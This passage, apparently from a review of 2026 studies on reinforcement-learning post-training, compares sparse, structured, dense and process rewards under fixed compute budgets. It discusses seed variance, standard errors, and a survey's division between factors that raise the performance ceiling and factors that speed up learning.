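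Other kinds of fine-tuning can be noisier still. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points across three seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change it tested. That figure may not apply to reinforcement learning. Verma sensibly suggests that one seed is enough to measure a quantity whose variation shows up within a single trial, such as an average over many prompts, but not to measure a difference between training methods.

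### Rewards at fixed compute budgets

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) examined how best to divide a fixed compute budget between generating outputs, updating the model and computing the reward. One stage tested every combination of three budgets, nine adapter sizes and four rewards, for 108 runs. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that training changes while the rest of the model stays fixed. Larger adapters take more compute to train, so those runs had fewer steps.

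All 108 runs trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The sparse reward was binary, the structured reward added credit for the format and form of the answer, and the dense reward gave partial credit for answers that were numerically close. The process-style reward combined correctness with an estimate of reasoning quality that took little compute. Another 27 runs replaced that estimate with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

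The table shows the best pass@1 found for each reward on 500 test questions. The last column shows reasoning quality for runs with a moderate number of updates, all scored by the same judge.

| Reward | Best pass@1 | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 70.8% | – |
| Structured | 69.8% | – |
| Dense | 70.2% | 0.780 |
| Process-style | 70.8% | 0.767 |
| Real process reward | 71.4% | 0.761 |

The highest and lowest pass@1 scores are eight questions apart, or 1.6 points. A score near 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so these results don't establish any ranking. Picking the best of several runs for each reward makes the scores depend even more on chance. The last three rewards are also in reverse order when ranked by the judge's scores, so the ranking can change with the measure.

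Wilhelm and Kao don't report whether the ranking of the rewards changed with the budget. They rescaled the training rewards separately for each reward and budget, so the results show which run did best under a given reward but not which reward did best. The budgets were probably too close together to reveal a change in ranking, since the largest was only about 2.2 times the smallest. They were also small, giving a 3-billion-parameter model between 23 and 70 updates on the study's schedule, compared with 768 in the code experiments of Li and colleagues.

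The groups were also too small to test graded rewards well. Each contained only two outputs, so under GRPO the model could learn from a dense reward which output was better, but not by how much. With the sparse reward, both outputs probably received the same reward in at least half the groups. If each output earns the reward with probability p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

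The study does show why equal compute matters when the reward is expensive. With the real process reward, a 7-billion-parameter model reads every token that the 3-billion-parameter model writes. By the study's accounting, this makes generating and scoring an output 10/3 times as expensive as generating it alone. With the cheap rewards, the runs with the highest reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates. If generation took the other 28%, adding the process reward model would cut the share for updates to

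0.72 / (0.72 + 0.28 × 10/3) = 44%

The researchers warn against concluding that process rewards need less learning. Comparing rewards after the same number of steps would ignore the extra compute that one of them uses, while giving both the same compute leaves that reward with fewer outputs or updates. The problem is smaller for program code, because the binary and pass-rate rewards can use the same test results.

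### Where reward shape fits in

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 150 studies and reports and uses the S-shaped curve to sort the causes of improvement. According to the survey, better data, better verifiers (the programs or models that check outputs), longer contexts and changes to the model's architecture can raise the ceiling. The choice of loss, sampling method, curriculum and numerical precision mostly affects how fast the model approaches it.

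Some of the evidence fits this division. In the trip-planning study by Wu and colleagues, the mix of easy and hard queries made far more difference than the choice among four rewards, although training in that comparison also stopped after a fixed number of passes.

Other evidence does not fit the survey's division between choices that affect speed and choices that affect the ceiling. In the early experiments of Khatri and colleagues, numerical precision and the loss both shifted the ceiling. They hardly changed it in the finished recipe with the 8-billion-parameter model, which agrees better with the survey, but higher precision still helped a larger model. The survey also classes distillation before reinforcement learning as affecting speed, whereas Sang and colleagues found that it helped a small model much more than four times the compute did. Li, Zhao and colleagues say that their sources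 cannot establish a causal ranking, so the division is best read as a set of hypotheses.

The survey's table of causes doesn't include reward shape. The closest item is updating the verifier, the only one the table marks as directly affecting both the performance ceiling and learning speed. Reward shape plausibly affects both too, because a graded reward does two different things.

A tiered reward breaks ties in groups where every attempt would otherwise get the same reward, which resembles a change in sampling. An experiment by Khatri and colleagues suggests that fewer ties alone may not raise the ceiling. They varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of attempts per step fixed. Larger groups are less often tied throughout, but the fitted curves hardly changed. However, each step also covered fewer problems, so the loss of variety could have offset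 any benefit from fewer ties.

A graded reward also determines which imperfect outputs the model should imitate, which is more a matter of verifier quality. CodeLift and the raw pass rate use the same hidden tests, but training collapsed with the raw pass rate and not with CodeLift. The quality of a verifier therefore depends on both the tests and how the reward combines their results.

When success is very rare, an experiment may be unable to distinguish slow learning from a low ceiling. Suppose a run has a ceiling of A = 0.60 but a Cmid of one million. At C = 16,000, its pass rate has risen only from 0.20 to 0.206, so the curve looks flat. A graded reward that cut Cmid to 2,000 would raise the pass rate at the same compute to 0.56, a gain of 35 points, even though the ceiling in the formula would be unchanged.
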